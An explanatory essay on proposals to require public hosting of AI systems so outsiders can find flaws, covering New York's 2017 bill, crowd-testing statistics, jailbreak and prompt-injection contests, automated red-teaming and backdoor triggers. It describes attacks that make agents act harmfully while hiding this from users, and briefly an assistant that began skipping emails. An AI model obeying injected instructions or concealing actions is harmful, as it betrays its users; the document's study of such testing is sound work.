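# Requiring AI systems to be hosted publicly so that outsiders can find their flaws

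## The proposal and the argument for it

Hosting an AI system publicly means running a version of it online that the public can query. Companies already do this by choice when they sell access to a chatbot. A proposed rule would require anyone who runs a complex AI system, such as a neural network, to give the public a version to test, a page for reporting flaws, or both. The idea comes from computer security, where outsiders have long found faults that a program's makers missed. Switzerland already requires public tests of its electronic voting systems, and in 2017 a member of the New York City Council tried to let residents test the city's algorithms. The case for extending the practice to AI begins with the fact that nobody can learn what a neural network will do just by reading it.

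### Why reading a neural network is not enough

In an ordinary program, a person wrote the rules and another person can check them. If a welfare agency's software refuses every claim above a certain income, the limit is written in the code, where an auditor can see whether it is wrong. In its testimony on the New York bill, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) said that programmers in Colorado wrote more than 900 mistakes into the state's public benefits system, and that pregnant women and cancer patients wrongly lost access to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Someone could have found those mistakes by patiently comparing the code with the state's written policies.

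A neural network has no such lines. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns any negative sum into zero. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting with random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The code for all this is short, and much the same code could run a network that reads X-rays and another that scores tax returns. The two differ in their weights, of which a large model has many billions. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before the New York City Council*, Stoyanovich (2017) told the city's legislators that the same algorithm, trained on two different datasets, may make different predictions and even different kinds of mistakes.

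Having a model's weights is of limited help in finding its flaws. Anyone who has them can compute the exact output for a given input, but there are too many inputs to check. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which is tiny by medical standards, can take 256 to the power of 784 forms, or about 10^1888. With the zero-or-pass units just described, it is possible in principle to reason about whole groups of inputs at once, because the network computes a linear formula for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units. But *n* units allow up to 2^*n* patterns, so even a toy network of 300 units allows up to about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A trained network realises only a fraction of these patterns, and mathematicians can prove narrow properties, for example that a slight change in brightness will not alter the label on a particular image. However,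 nobody knows how to write "never gives dangerous medical advice" as a property of that kind. Researchers who study the insides of networks can attach a meaning to many of the parts, which may explain an output after the fact, but they cannot yet list the inputs on which a model will go wrong.

Finding an AI system's flaws requires running it. Testing can show that a flaw exists but not that none does, so the flaws found depend largely on who chooses the inputs. A nurse or a teenager will think of inputs that a developer's staff would not.

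The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that some legal scholars have also come to doubt the value of publishing code, because disclosure has limited value when what is disclosed is too complex to understand. The essay itself defends disclosure, arguing that citizens should know which systems govern them. Even simple algorithms can confuse people. New York matches children to high schools with a procedure explained on Wikipedia, but a former official who helped introduce it told Education Week that many people still did not understand it.

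### What the rule would require

The first of the two possible duties is to provide a hosted version, a copy of the system that the public may experiment on. It may differ from the deployed system, the one used on real people or tasks. For instance, a city could host a copy of its fraud model with no connection to the claims database, and a hospital could fill its copy with invented patients. Testers would have query access, meaning they could send inputs and see outputs but not the code or the weights. The operator may return only a decision or a detailed score, and may allow ten queries a day or ten thousand. Detailed scores and high query limits help testers, but they help equally with model extraction, in which someone uses query access to recover a model's parameters or train a copy of it.

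The other duty is to keep a public reporting page, where anyone can tell the operator about a flaw. The page can exist without a hosted version. For example, a woman whom the deployed system wrongly refused a benefit could use it to report the error. A hosted version without a reporting page would be odd, because someone who found a flaw could publish it but would have no established way to get it fixed.

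A flaw here means any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. Examples include underrating the pain of one group of patients and leaking private data. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. One kind specific to AI is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if the same method works across a whole set of forbidden requests.

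Many software companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. The company decides which systems are in scope and how much to pay for each kind of flaw. Someone must then triage the reports, sorting them by validity and severity. Testers who fear a lawsuit may stay away even if the company offers to pay them. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith testers from legal action and from losing their accounts.

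Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes it after an agreed time. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers during the repair, and the deadline stops the operator from ignoring the report indefinitely. AI complicates this slightly because several firms may have built products on one model, in which case the finder has to tell all of them.

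Public hosting differs from releasing the weights. People who download a model's weights can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. With a hosted version, the weights stay on the operator's computers, and the operator can log queries, slow them down or shut the system off. Ordinary commercial release resembles the proposal more closely, but the company chooses what to offer and to whom, and its terms may forbid the probing that would expose a flaw. Many consequential systems are also never sold to the public. Government agencies, for example, use AI on people who are not customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites a study of American federal agencies in which nearly half of 157 uses of AI came from commercial vendors or from partnerships with private firms.

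In a closed audit, selected outsiders examine a system, usually under confidentiality and with deeper access than the public would get. The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines a similar process, a "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. Closed auditors may see training data and internal records that no hosted version would reveal. But a closed audit has few examiners, and it leaves out people the operator would not have thought to invite.

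### New York City's bill of 2017

The closest known attempt at a hosting duty for algorithms in general began with Int. 1696, a bill that James Vacca, chair of the City Council's technology committee, introduced on 24 August 2017. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), the fullest history of the episode, Vacca had been unable to answer constituents who asked about the outcomes of the city's automated systems. His bill would have required agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people to publish the source code. It would also have created a hosting duty by requiring the agencies to let any user "submit data into such system for self-testing" and receive the results.

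The committee held its hearing on 16 October 2017, and most of the public comments favoured the bill. The most forceful objections were to publishing the code. Don Sunderland, of the city's information technology department, said that publication would hand out "a roadmap for bad actors to attack crucial city systems", and that the city might struggle even to identify the relevant code for some older software. Taline Sanassarian of Tech NYC, a trade group, predicted that companies would be less willing to do business with the city. Levinson-Waldman (2017), in *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice*, told the committee that the police had used a similar argument elsewhere to protect their crime-prediction software, saying that criminals with the code could work out where officers would patrol. She thought the risk remote, because such programs mark areas where officers spend part of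 a shift, not where each officer is.

Self-testing drew fewer objections, and of a different kind. *My notes of the NYCC Tech Committee meeting* (abehmiel, 2017) records several of them, though the attendee who wrote it warned that it might contain errors. City officials apparently said that users could fabricate data to get the answers they wanted and that departments would have to write new software to make testing possible. A researcher from Cornell Tech said that testing a system from outside usually takes thousands of queries. Stoyanovich, who supported the bill's aim, worried that residents would not understand the results. A person who enters her details and receives a score of 42 does not learn why she got it, how she compares with others, or what she could do about it.

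The complaint about fabricated data is weak in one respect, because every test input is fabricated. But an applicant might discover by trial and error which answers qualify for a benefit and then give those answers falsely. The danger is greater when a model relies more on facts the agency cannot check. A cap on queries would make this harder, but it would also hamper honest testers who need thousands of queries. The score of 42 may mean little to one resident, but a researcher may learn a great deal from such scores by submitting a thousand pairs of claims that differ only in the postcode. Stoyanovich wanted both public self-testing with results people could understand and an auditor with access to more data than the public could see.

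Other supporters asked for more than Vacca had proposed. In *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, Hidalgo (2017), speaking for the civic technology group BetaNYC, proposed a single public catalogue listing a named contact and a testing method for each algorithm. This comes close to combining a hosted version with a reporting page.

An intermediate draft of the council's bill would instead have required the mayor to publish a list of the city's automated decision systems, along with either a plan for releasing technical information or the reasons for not releasing it. On 7 December 2017 the committee removed all the disclosure requirements and kept only a task force to study the subject. The council passed this version 47 to 0, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without the mayor's signature. The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems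 used by agencies* (2018) called for nonbinding recommendations from the task force on six matters, including how people might obtain an explanation of a decision and how the public might "meaningfully assess" each system.

The law defined an automated decision system so broadly that a spreadsheet with a summation formula might count, and the members spent months on alternatives without agreeing on one. In April 2019, nearly a year after their appointment, the chairs admitted to the council that the group had not examined any system the city used. By the time the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reported in November, it had reviewed four, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. It recommended a central office to guide agencies, a method for ranking systems by priority, internal checks for unequal effects on protected groups and an online portal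 where people could send questions or comments about particular decisions. It did not recommend public self-testing. Meredith Whittaker, one of the members, complained in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information, and said the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

That verdict is harsh, since the portal would at least be a modest reporting page, and the mayor created an algorithms officer post on the day the report came out. The city also began reporting yearly on its agencies' tools under the New York City Council's *Annual reporting on algorithmic tools*, a 2022 law. The testing clause never returned, although a student commentator in Fordham IPLJ's *New York City’s Push for Accountable Algorithms* had urged the city to let the public enter data into some of its black-box systems and compare the results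 with real decisions.

No other jurisdiction appears to require public hosting of AI systems in general, though legislatures have been active enough in 2025 and 2026 that a recent law may have been missed. Some narrower duties exist. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050 Performance differences across subpopulations*, a public agency that deploys facial recognition must require the provider to offer a programming interface, or some other technical means, for "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. If the tests reveal such differences, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to mitigate them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). The law therefore compels query access to an AI system, though the word "legitimate" leaves it unclear whether any member of the public may run tests.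 Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* points out that nothing in the law enforces an adequate response from the agency. Idaho has opened the records behind its pretrial risk scores to the public, though not a running copy of the system, and EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) explains that the state bars vendors from claiming trade secrecy.

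### The argument in five premises

Stripped to its parts, the argument for compulsory public hosting runs as follows.

1. Many outsiders find flaws that developers and a few chosen examiners miss.
2. Those flaws show in a hosted version.
3. The gain from finding them exceeds what attackers and copiers learn from the same access.
4. Finders report the flaws, and operators repair them.
5. Compulsion achieves this where voluntary release and closed audits do not.

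The full rule depends on all of these premises, so the case for it is weaker than the case for any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion about a one in three chance. In practice the premises are matters of degree, and may hold for one system and fail for another. The reporting page needs less support because it can collect flaws that people meet in the deployed system, whether or not a hosted version would show them, and it gives people who want to copy the model nothing to query. A reader who doubts only that hosting should be compulsory still has good reason to applaud a company that hosts its model voluntarily.

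New York's experience supports part of the argument and weakens another part. The city's crime laboratory had built its own software for analysing complex DNA samples, and former employees and outside scientists called it into question. Route Fifty's *New York City moves to create accountability for algorithms* (2017) reports that the code stayed secret until a federal judge granted a motion by the news organisation ProPublica, which then published it. The tool could not take into account that relatives share DNA, and its inventors had acknowledged a 30 percent margin of error in one key input. Outsiders therefore made a case against the tool that the laboratory had not made itself. But they relied on documents, expertise and eventually the code, so the episode does not show that querying a hosted copy would have been enough. It also weakens the hope that operators will repair the flaws outsiders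 find. The city had stopped using the tool for new cases, but its chief medical examiner said she was "totally confident" in past work, and officials saw no need to revisit the thousands of criminal cases that had relied on it.

New York's experience is evidence that public bodies disclose more under legal pressure than on request. In 2016 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked the city's police for records about their predictive software and received a one-page refusal. It lost an appeal within the department and then sued, and documents began to arrive almost at once. The task force, which could only ask, saw four systems in eighteen months. This does not show whether a compulsory public test would work better than a compulsory closed audit, which is a harder comparison to make.

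How well the premises hold will depend on the system, and three different cases can help test them. In the first, a city's welfare agency uses a model to flag benefit claims as likely fraud, and claimants may lose income because of its mistakes. In a similar case, the AI Now Institute (2019) reports that several New York small business owners lost food subsidy payments because of a flawed algorithm. In the second, a hospital uses a diagnostic model from an outside vendor, which may have tested it on patients unlike the hospital's own. In the third, a developer withholds a general model from release because it is so powerful, and a duty to host it would give the public access to it.

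## Whether many outside testers find more than a few

Suppose a flaw shows up in a fraction *p* of the queries people send to a system. If the queries are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a flaw that appears once in 100,000 queries, 3,000 queries give a chance of about 3%, and 300,000 give about 95%. A chatbot that answers a million queries a day would show the flaw to about ten people daily.

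By the same formula, if *n* independent queries produce no failure, *p* is probably below 3/*n*, because a more common flaw would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing. Three thousand queries without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only flaws that appear more often than once in a thousand queries.

By itself this is only an argument for many queries, and one engineer with a script can send 300,000 in an afternoon. The case for many testers depends on the fact that one person's queries are not independent, because her habits, language and knowledge shape everything she types. Suppose that one person in a hundred asks the kind of question that triggers a certain flaw, and that the flaw then appears in one in a thousand of that person's queries. Averaged over everyone, *p* is again 1 in 100,000. Three testers who send 100,000 queries each have only about a 3% chance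 of finding the flaw, because probably none of them asks that kind of question. Three hundred testers who send 1,000 queries each have about an 85% chance, although the total number of queries is the same.

Testers may also resemble one another too much. They read the same forums and copy the same tricks, and an organiser usually tells them all what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions varied. They then had an AI model make 22,500 attacks on five other models, changing only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined it. Human testers may respond differently, though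 the instructions were adapted from ones written for people. Even a thousand testers are unlikely to report that a model gives bad advice about insulin if they were all asked to look for chemical weapons advice.

### Estimating what the testers have missed

The number of flaws found only once is a useful clue to how many remain, which the total number found does not reveal. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have not yet seen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to software testing, treating each test input as a captured insect and each kind of behaviour as a species.

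The simplest of these methods, the Good-Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next query reveals a new flaw at *f*/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries so far and *f* is the number of flaws that have appeared exactly once. If 10,000 queries have exposed twelve flaws, five of them only once, the estimate is 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. A query picked at random from the 10,000 has this same chance of showing a flaw that the other 9,999 do not, because exactly five queries do so.

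If the testers have found no flaws, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the method can still give an upper bound if every kind of behaviour is counted, harmless or not. If 40 kinds of behaviour have each appeared only once in 10,000 queries, the chance that the next query shows a new kind is about 0.4%, and the chance that it shows a new kind of failure cannot be higher. A kind of behaviour can be a path through the code in an ordinary program, but with a chatbot somebody has to decide which answers belong together, and a finer classification produces more kinds seen only once.

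The estimate applies only to more queries of the same sort. If doctors have tested a diagnostic model and patients then start using it, the estimate from the doctors' tests is little guide to what the patients will find. Testers also change their approach when something works. To check whether this makes the estimate inaccurate, Böhme ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds software varied inputs and builds on the more interesting ones, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates remained reasonably accurate. But people in a crowd also copy each other, so the method is probably less reliable for them.

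As the common flaws run out, each new one takes longer to find. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bug bounties on the platform HackerOne. In their model, a researcher's chance of reaching each further bug is a fixed fraction of the chance of reaching the one before. If the fraction is 0.8, someone sure of finding one bug can expect to find no more than five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...), however long she keeps looking. In the data, discoveries fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since a programme's launch, so the tenth week brought about 40% as many as the first and the hundredth about 16%. The decline was partly due to researchers leaving for newer programmes, where the easy bugs had not yet been found.

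Maillart and colleagues also found that the number of bugs grew more than proportionally with the number of researchers. This is weaker evidence for large crowds than it seems, because a company with a lot of software has more bugs to find and probably attracts more researchers too. The limit on what each person finds is more useful, because it suggests that a fixed panel of examiners will run out of flaws it can find. The remedy would be to bring in new people, which is easier when anyone may take part.

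### Anthropic's two tests

In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported on two attempts by outsiders to defeat the same kind of safeguard, one by invited testers and one open to anyone. The safeguard was a set of classifiers that screened what users typed and what the company's model Claude answered. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

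The invited testers had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Some 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. The public demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. Its chart shows all 339 passing the first question, so the count may leave out visitors who didn't pass it.

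The two tests differed too much to show that an open crowd succeeds where a selected group fails. The invited testers faced a prototype so strict that it refused many harmless questions, while the public faced a later version that refused far fewer. The public also had fewer questions to get through, and an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have had to find this out by following the instructions. The prizes differed as well. The public demo began without any, and two days in Anthropic offered $10,000 for passing every level and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak.

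Even if the two tests had been identical, the difference in results could easily have been luck. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of testing would produce none about 44% of the time.

The demo is better evidence of how long a test should last and how rare successful testers are. If Anthropic had closed it after five days, it would have reported that nobody got through. Only four of the 339 participants passed every level, so a random panel of ten participants would have had about an 11% chance of including any of those four. A sensible company would instead choose people with a record of success, so the question is whether it can recognise in advance who will succeed.

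### The Gray Swan competitions

Two much larger contests show how successes are spread among testers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where people compete to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to send email or edit files. Most of the successful attacks in these contests were prompt injections, instructions that an attacker inserts into what the agent reads.

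The 2025 contest ran for a month in March and April, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every setting. The paper's abstract calls the participants experts, although Gray Swan (2025) also gave prizes to first-timers. The participants were enthusiasts who chose to attack chatbots, and they may not be much like the nurse or the teenager whose unusual questions a public test is supposed to attract.

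Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later, three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. To succeed, a tester usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

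The number of successes against each model rose in a nearly straight line as attempts accumulated, whereas discoveries in the bounty data slow down. The counting rules could explain the difference. A bounty normally pays for each bug once, but the contest counted every successful attempt unless its text exactly matched an earlier one on the same model and task, so a tester with one good trick could reword it and score again. A single trick that worked 3% of the time would produce a straight line for as long as people kept using it.

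The straight lines therefore show that no model ran out of inputs that could break it, but not that the crowd kept discovering new flaws. Checking that would require plotting the number of different tricks against the number of attempts, which would also allow a Good-Turing estimate. The closest the paper comes is a search for groups of almost identical attacks that worked in at least three settings. It found five groups, and in four of them all the attacks came from one person. When most discoveries have been made by only one person each, others probably remain to be made. But this is weak evidence, because the search grouped attacks by their wording, and one person's attacks naturally resemble each other.

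The top 50 participants in the contest accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But if the 50 people who made the most attempts also had the most successes, which is likely but not certain, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. They differed in how much they tried, averaging nearly 4,800 attempts each, against about 80 for the other 414 participants.

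Those 414 people still produced roughly a thousand successes. The paper does not report how many of these exploited a flaw that the top 50 had missed. If none did, a panel of 50 would have done as well as the crowd.

The 2025 leaderboard gives some reason to doubt that many testers find more than a few. Gray Swan reports that the top five participants tied at 924 different breaks each. Since 924 is 22 times 42, it looks as if 42 tasks counted towards the ranking and each of these participants broke all 22 models on every task. If so, any one of the five could have told the developers which models failed at which tasks, and the other two thousand participants mostly added different ways to make the models fail.

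However, nobody knew beforehand who the five would be. An open contest finds good testers as well as flaws, and Gray Swan and the UK institute evidently agreed, since they offered fast-tracked job interviews to the top ten. A developer could hold one open contest and hire the winners. The bounty data suggest that the winners would eventually stop finding new flaws too, so the developer might have to hold another contest.

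Small groups of professionals can be productive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, the researchers hired seven experts through a specialist company. In 144 hours, and for about $20,000, the experts submitted 2,894 attacks. Of these, 386 worked against at least one model, a success rate of 13%, compared with about 3% in the later Gray Swan contest. But each success cost about $52, while the contest paid less than $5 per success in prize money.

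Neither comparison means much, because the tasks, models and definitions of success differed, and prize money is only part of a contest's cost. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) addresses this problem by examining when a success rate from red-teaming can count as a measurement of safety.

A flaw found in one model often exists in others, which makes finding it more valuable. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI argues that contests also test how well a system withstands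 people who adapt to it, which a fixed set of test questions cannot do.

Newer models are harder to break. In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval published the email address of an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and challenged people to make it reveal a secret. By June, according to Willison (2026), some 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without success. If the attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of any one attempt succeeding below one in 2,000.

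The testers were not independent of one another. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval recounts that after a few hundred attacks the assistant began skipping emails and wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Later testers were therefore attacking an assistant that earlier attacks had made more cautious. Most people also gave up after a single email, and Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, believes that AI companies' training against such attacks is working, but he still would not trust an assistant like this where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

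### Flaws that nobody listed

The organisers of all these contests told people what to aim at. Public testing may be more valuable for flaws that nobody has thought to list. The best-known example predates all of the contests. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping tool, a neural network that chose which part of a picture to show in the preview, seemed to show white faces more often than Black ones. They posted tall images with a face at each end to see which one appeared. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before releasing it and said it had found none.

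The company then ran a larger study, which found that, compared with equal treatment, the tool did favour white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. In 2021 the company stopped using the tool for most pictures, published the code and offered prizes for finding further biases. The winning entry showed that the model preferred faces that were younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

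This case supports the premise in a way that the jailbreak contests cannot. The people who found the flaw had no special skill and had access only to the ordinary product, yet they found something the company had looked for and missed. The examples that spread were the most striking ones, however, and only a systematic comparison of many pairs of faces established how large the bias was.

It also helped that anyone could see the fault, since it takes no expertise to notice that a cropping tool has cut out a face. A welfare claimant flagged for fraud knows whether her own claim was honest, but not whether the model flags people like her too often. Most people could not tell whether a hospital's model had misread an X-ray, so a crowd of radiologists would be useful there, but ten thousand laypeople might add very little.

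In August 2023, DEF CON, the annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas where Twitter awarded its prizes, hosted an AI red-teaming exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes it as the largest up to that time. About 2,200 people took 50-minute turns at laptops connected to models from eight companies, and held more than 17,000 conversations. The format added variety by bringing in students and others who had never attacked a model before, but the short turns were poor for depth. Anthropic's demo needed more than five days to produce its first complete success.

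A smaller exercise followed in 2024. About 500 people tested OLMo, an openly available language model, and could earn money by showing that its documentation was wrong or incomplete. This gave testers more freedom to decide what counted as a problem. DEF CON hosted a third exercise in 2025.

Critics have drawn a more pessimistic lesson from the 2023 event. *Comparison requires valid measurement* quotes one group as concluding that red-teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" that AI causes in human settings. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most exercises concentrate on the model and neglect the people and institutions around it, and that most testing is in English. A larger and more varied crowd could fix the language problem but not the neglect of people and institutions, because a thousand people querying a copy of a hospital's model will learn nothing about how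 the hospital's doctors use the output.

### Human crowds and automated testers

The premise that many outside testers find more flaws than a few is harder to defend now that machines can do much of the testing. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained specifically to attack other models. It trained against a changing set of defenders. The attacker earned a reward for each valid break, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task, so each side had to improve as the other did. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a trial against the company's older model GPT-5.1 on a replica of the later Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers in 13%.

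The gap is large, but it is not quite clear what the 13% measures. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the comparison in terms of average success rates. A crowd whose average attack seldom works may still have broken most of the scenarios at least once, which is enough for a developer who wants a list of flaws.

Wallace and colleagues warn that the result does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The contests provide some evidence for this. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already described what appears to be the same idea in 2025, as a common strategy in that year's contest.

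OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the Gray Swan contest against it, none of them worked, apart from one that the automatic judge had wrongly marked as a success. A developer with a good automated tester can evidently fix, before release, many of the flaws that a crowd would find. But these attacks were written for other models, and people facing GPT-5.6 would have changed their methods when the old ones failed. Dziemian and colleagues hoped to repeat their contest every quarter with the latest models, which would test this, but no results from a later round seem to have appeared by December 2026.

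Few organisations have anything like GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use. Training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. The automated services that other firms can buy look weaker. *GreyZone* (2026) tested four of them on ten applications, and together they covered only 18 of 46 attack scenarios. Automated testers do better in conventional computer security. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a December 2025 study with Stanford in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at breaking into real computer systems with permission, at a fraction of the cost.

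Some automated testers depend on attack techniques that crowds of people devised. Gray Swan sells one called Shade, which the developer of the Beam model commissioned to attack its system before release. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Shade's training included techniques that people had used in the Gray Swan arena, and it made up to 200 attempts at each scenario.

This division of labour changes what a public test is for. A crowd used to be one of the few ways to reach 300,000 queries. A developer can now generate that many by machine, and so can an outsider with query access and some money. It is still hard to know what to look for. Feffer and colleagues similarly point out that automated red-teaming depends on instructions that a person wrote, and tends to find the harms those instructions describe. If a city's fraud model wrongly flags people who are paid in cash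 at irregular intervals, an automated tester could confirm it within minutes, but someone would first have to suspect it. That person is most likely to be a claimant who is paid that way, or an adviser who has seen three such clients in a month.

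## What testers can learn from a hosted version

A claimant who suspects that the city's fraud model flags people paid in cash can test this on a hosted version by submitting pairs of invented claims that differ only in how the claimant is paid. Whether her result also holds for the deployed system depends on how closely the two versions match. Even if they matched perfectly, she would miss some flaws.

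### What each level of access reveals

The next level beyond query access covers the software around the model, including the source code, the operator's standing instructions to the model and the documents it can look up. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also includes logs and records of the tools an agent has used. A business that deploys another firm's model typically has all of this but not the weights, and the hospital with an outside vendor is probably in that position.

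A tester who has the weights can run the model without limit, see the values it computes internally and calculate how each small change to an input would change the output. A computer can use that calculation to search for failures methodically, while a tester who can only send the model queries has to guess or try many inputs. In practice, outsiders mostly get query access, and only if the developer agrees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

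Each level suits different flaws:

| Flaw | Query access | Source code and surrounding software | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or biased outputs | Yes, given enough well-chosen queries | Partly: shows rules and cut-offs, but not what the model will answer | Yes, with a more thorough search |
| Leaks of training data | Some, if the tester recognises them | Only if the training data comes with the code | More, but someone still has to recognise them |
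| Insecure software | Only faults within reach of the interface | Yes | No |
| Hidden triggers | Only by luck | Yes if a programmer wrote the trigger, no if the model learned it | Sometimes |
| Behaviour that appears only with real tools or private data | Only if the hosted version has realistic copies of them | Partly: shows what the system may do, and logs show what it has done | Little, without the tools and data |

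The best person to test for leaks of training data may be the person whose data leaked. A stranger who sees a plausible medical record cannot tell whether the model memorised it or made it up, but a newspaper can recognise its own articles. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 with evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles word for word. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that the newspaper's examples are hard to replicate, so outsiders do not know how typical they were.

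A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a feature of the input that switches a model to different behaviour. Suppose a contractor trained the fraud model to clear any claim containing a certain string of eight letters. There are 26^8 such strings, or about 209 billion, so trying them all at a million a day would take about 570 years. If the contractor had instead put the rule in the code, a careful reader might find it in an afternoon. Researchers found serious flaws in Switzerland's electronic voting system by reading its source code.

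Code and training records can also show what a developer was aiming at. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that the company did not detect the problem until 2019 and that the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Anyone who had read the formula would have seen the extra weight, but would not necessarily have predicted its effect.

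### Whether query access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, raise five objections to relying on queries alone.

- There are too many possible inputs, so testers fall back on guesses about which ones matter, and the guesses miss backdoors and other rare failures.
- Testers cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer.
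- The results can mislead. A model may pass a simple test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers to it.
- Explanations worked out from inputs and outputs are often wrong, and so are the reasons that language models give for their own decisions.
- An example of a failure says little about how to repair it.

Casper and his co-authors therefore want auditors to have the weights, along with training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. With the weights, auditors could also train the model a little further, which can bring back dangerous abilities that the developer had suppressed but not removed.

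mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone who audits algorithms for a living, rejects all five objections. In her view an audit should establish whether a system is harming people. Finding out why is a job for engineers, and an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care how it reasons. She also denies that she has to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people.

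This reply is persuasive for the welfare agency, where the harm is a pattern in thousands of decisions. It is less persuasive for the withheld general model, because the worst thing such a model might do may not have happened yet, in which case it will not be in any historical data. The reply also supports public hosting less than it seems to, because historical records make her audits thorough, and a member of the public with a hosted version does not have them.

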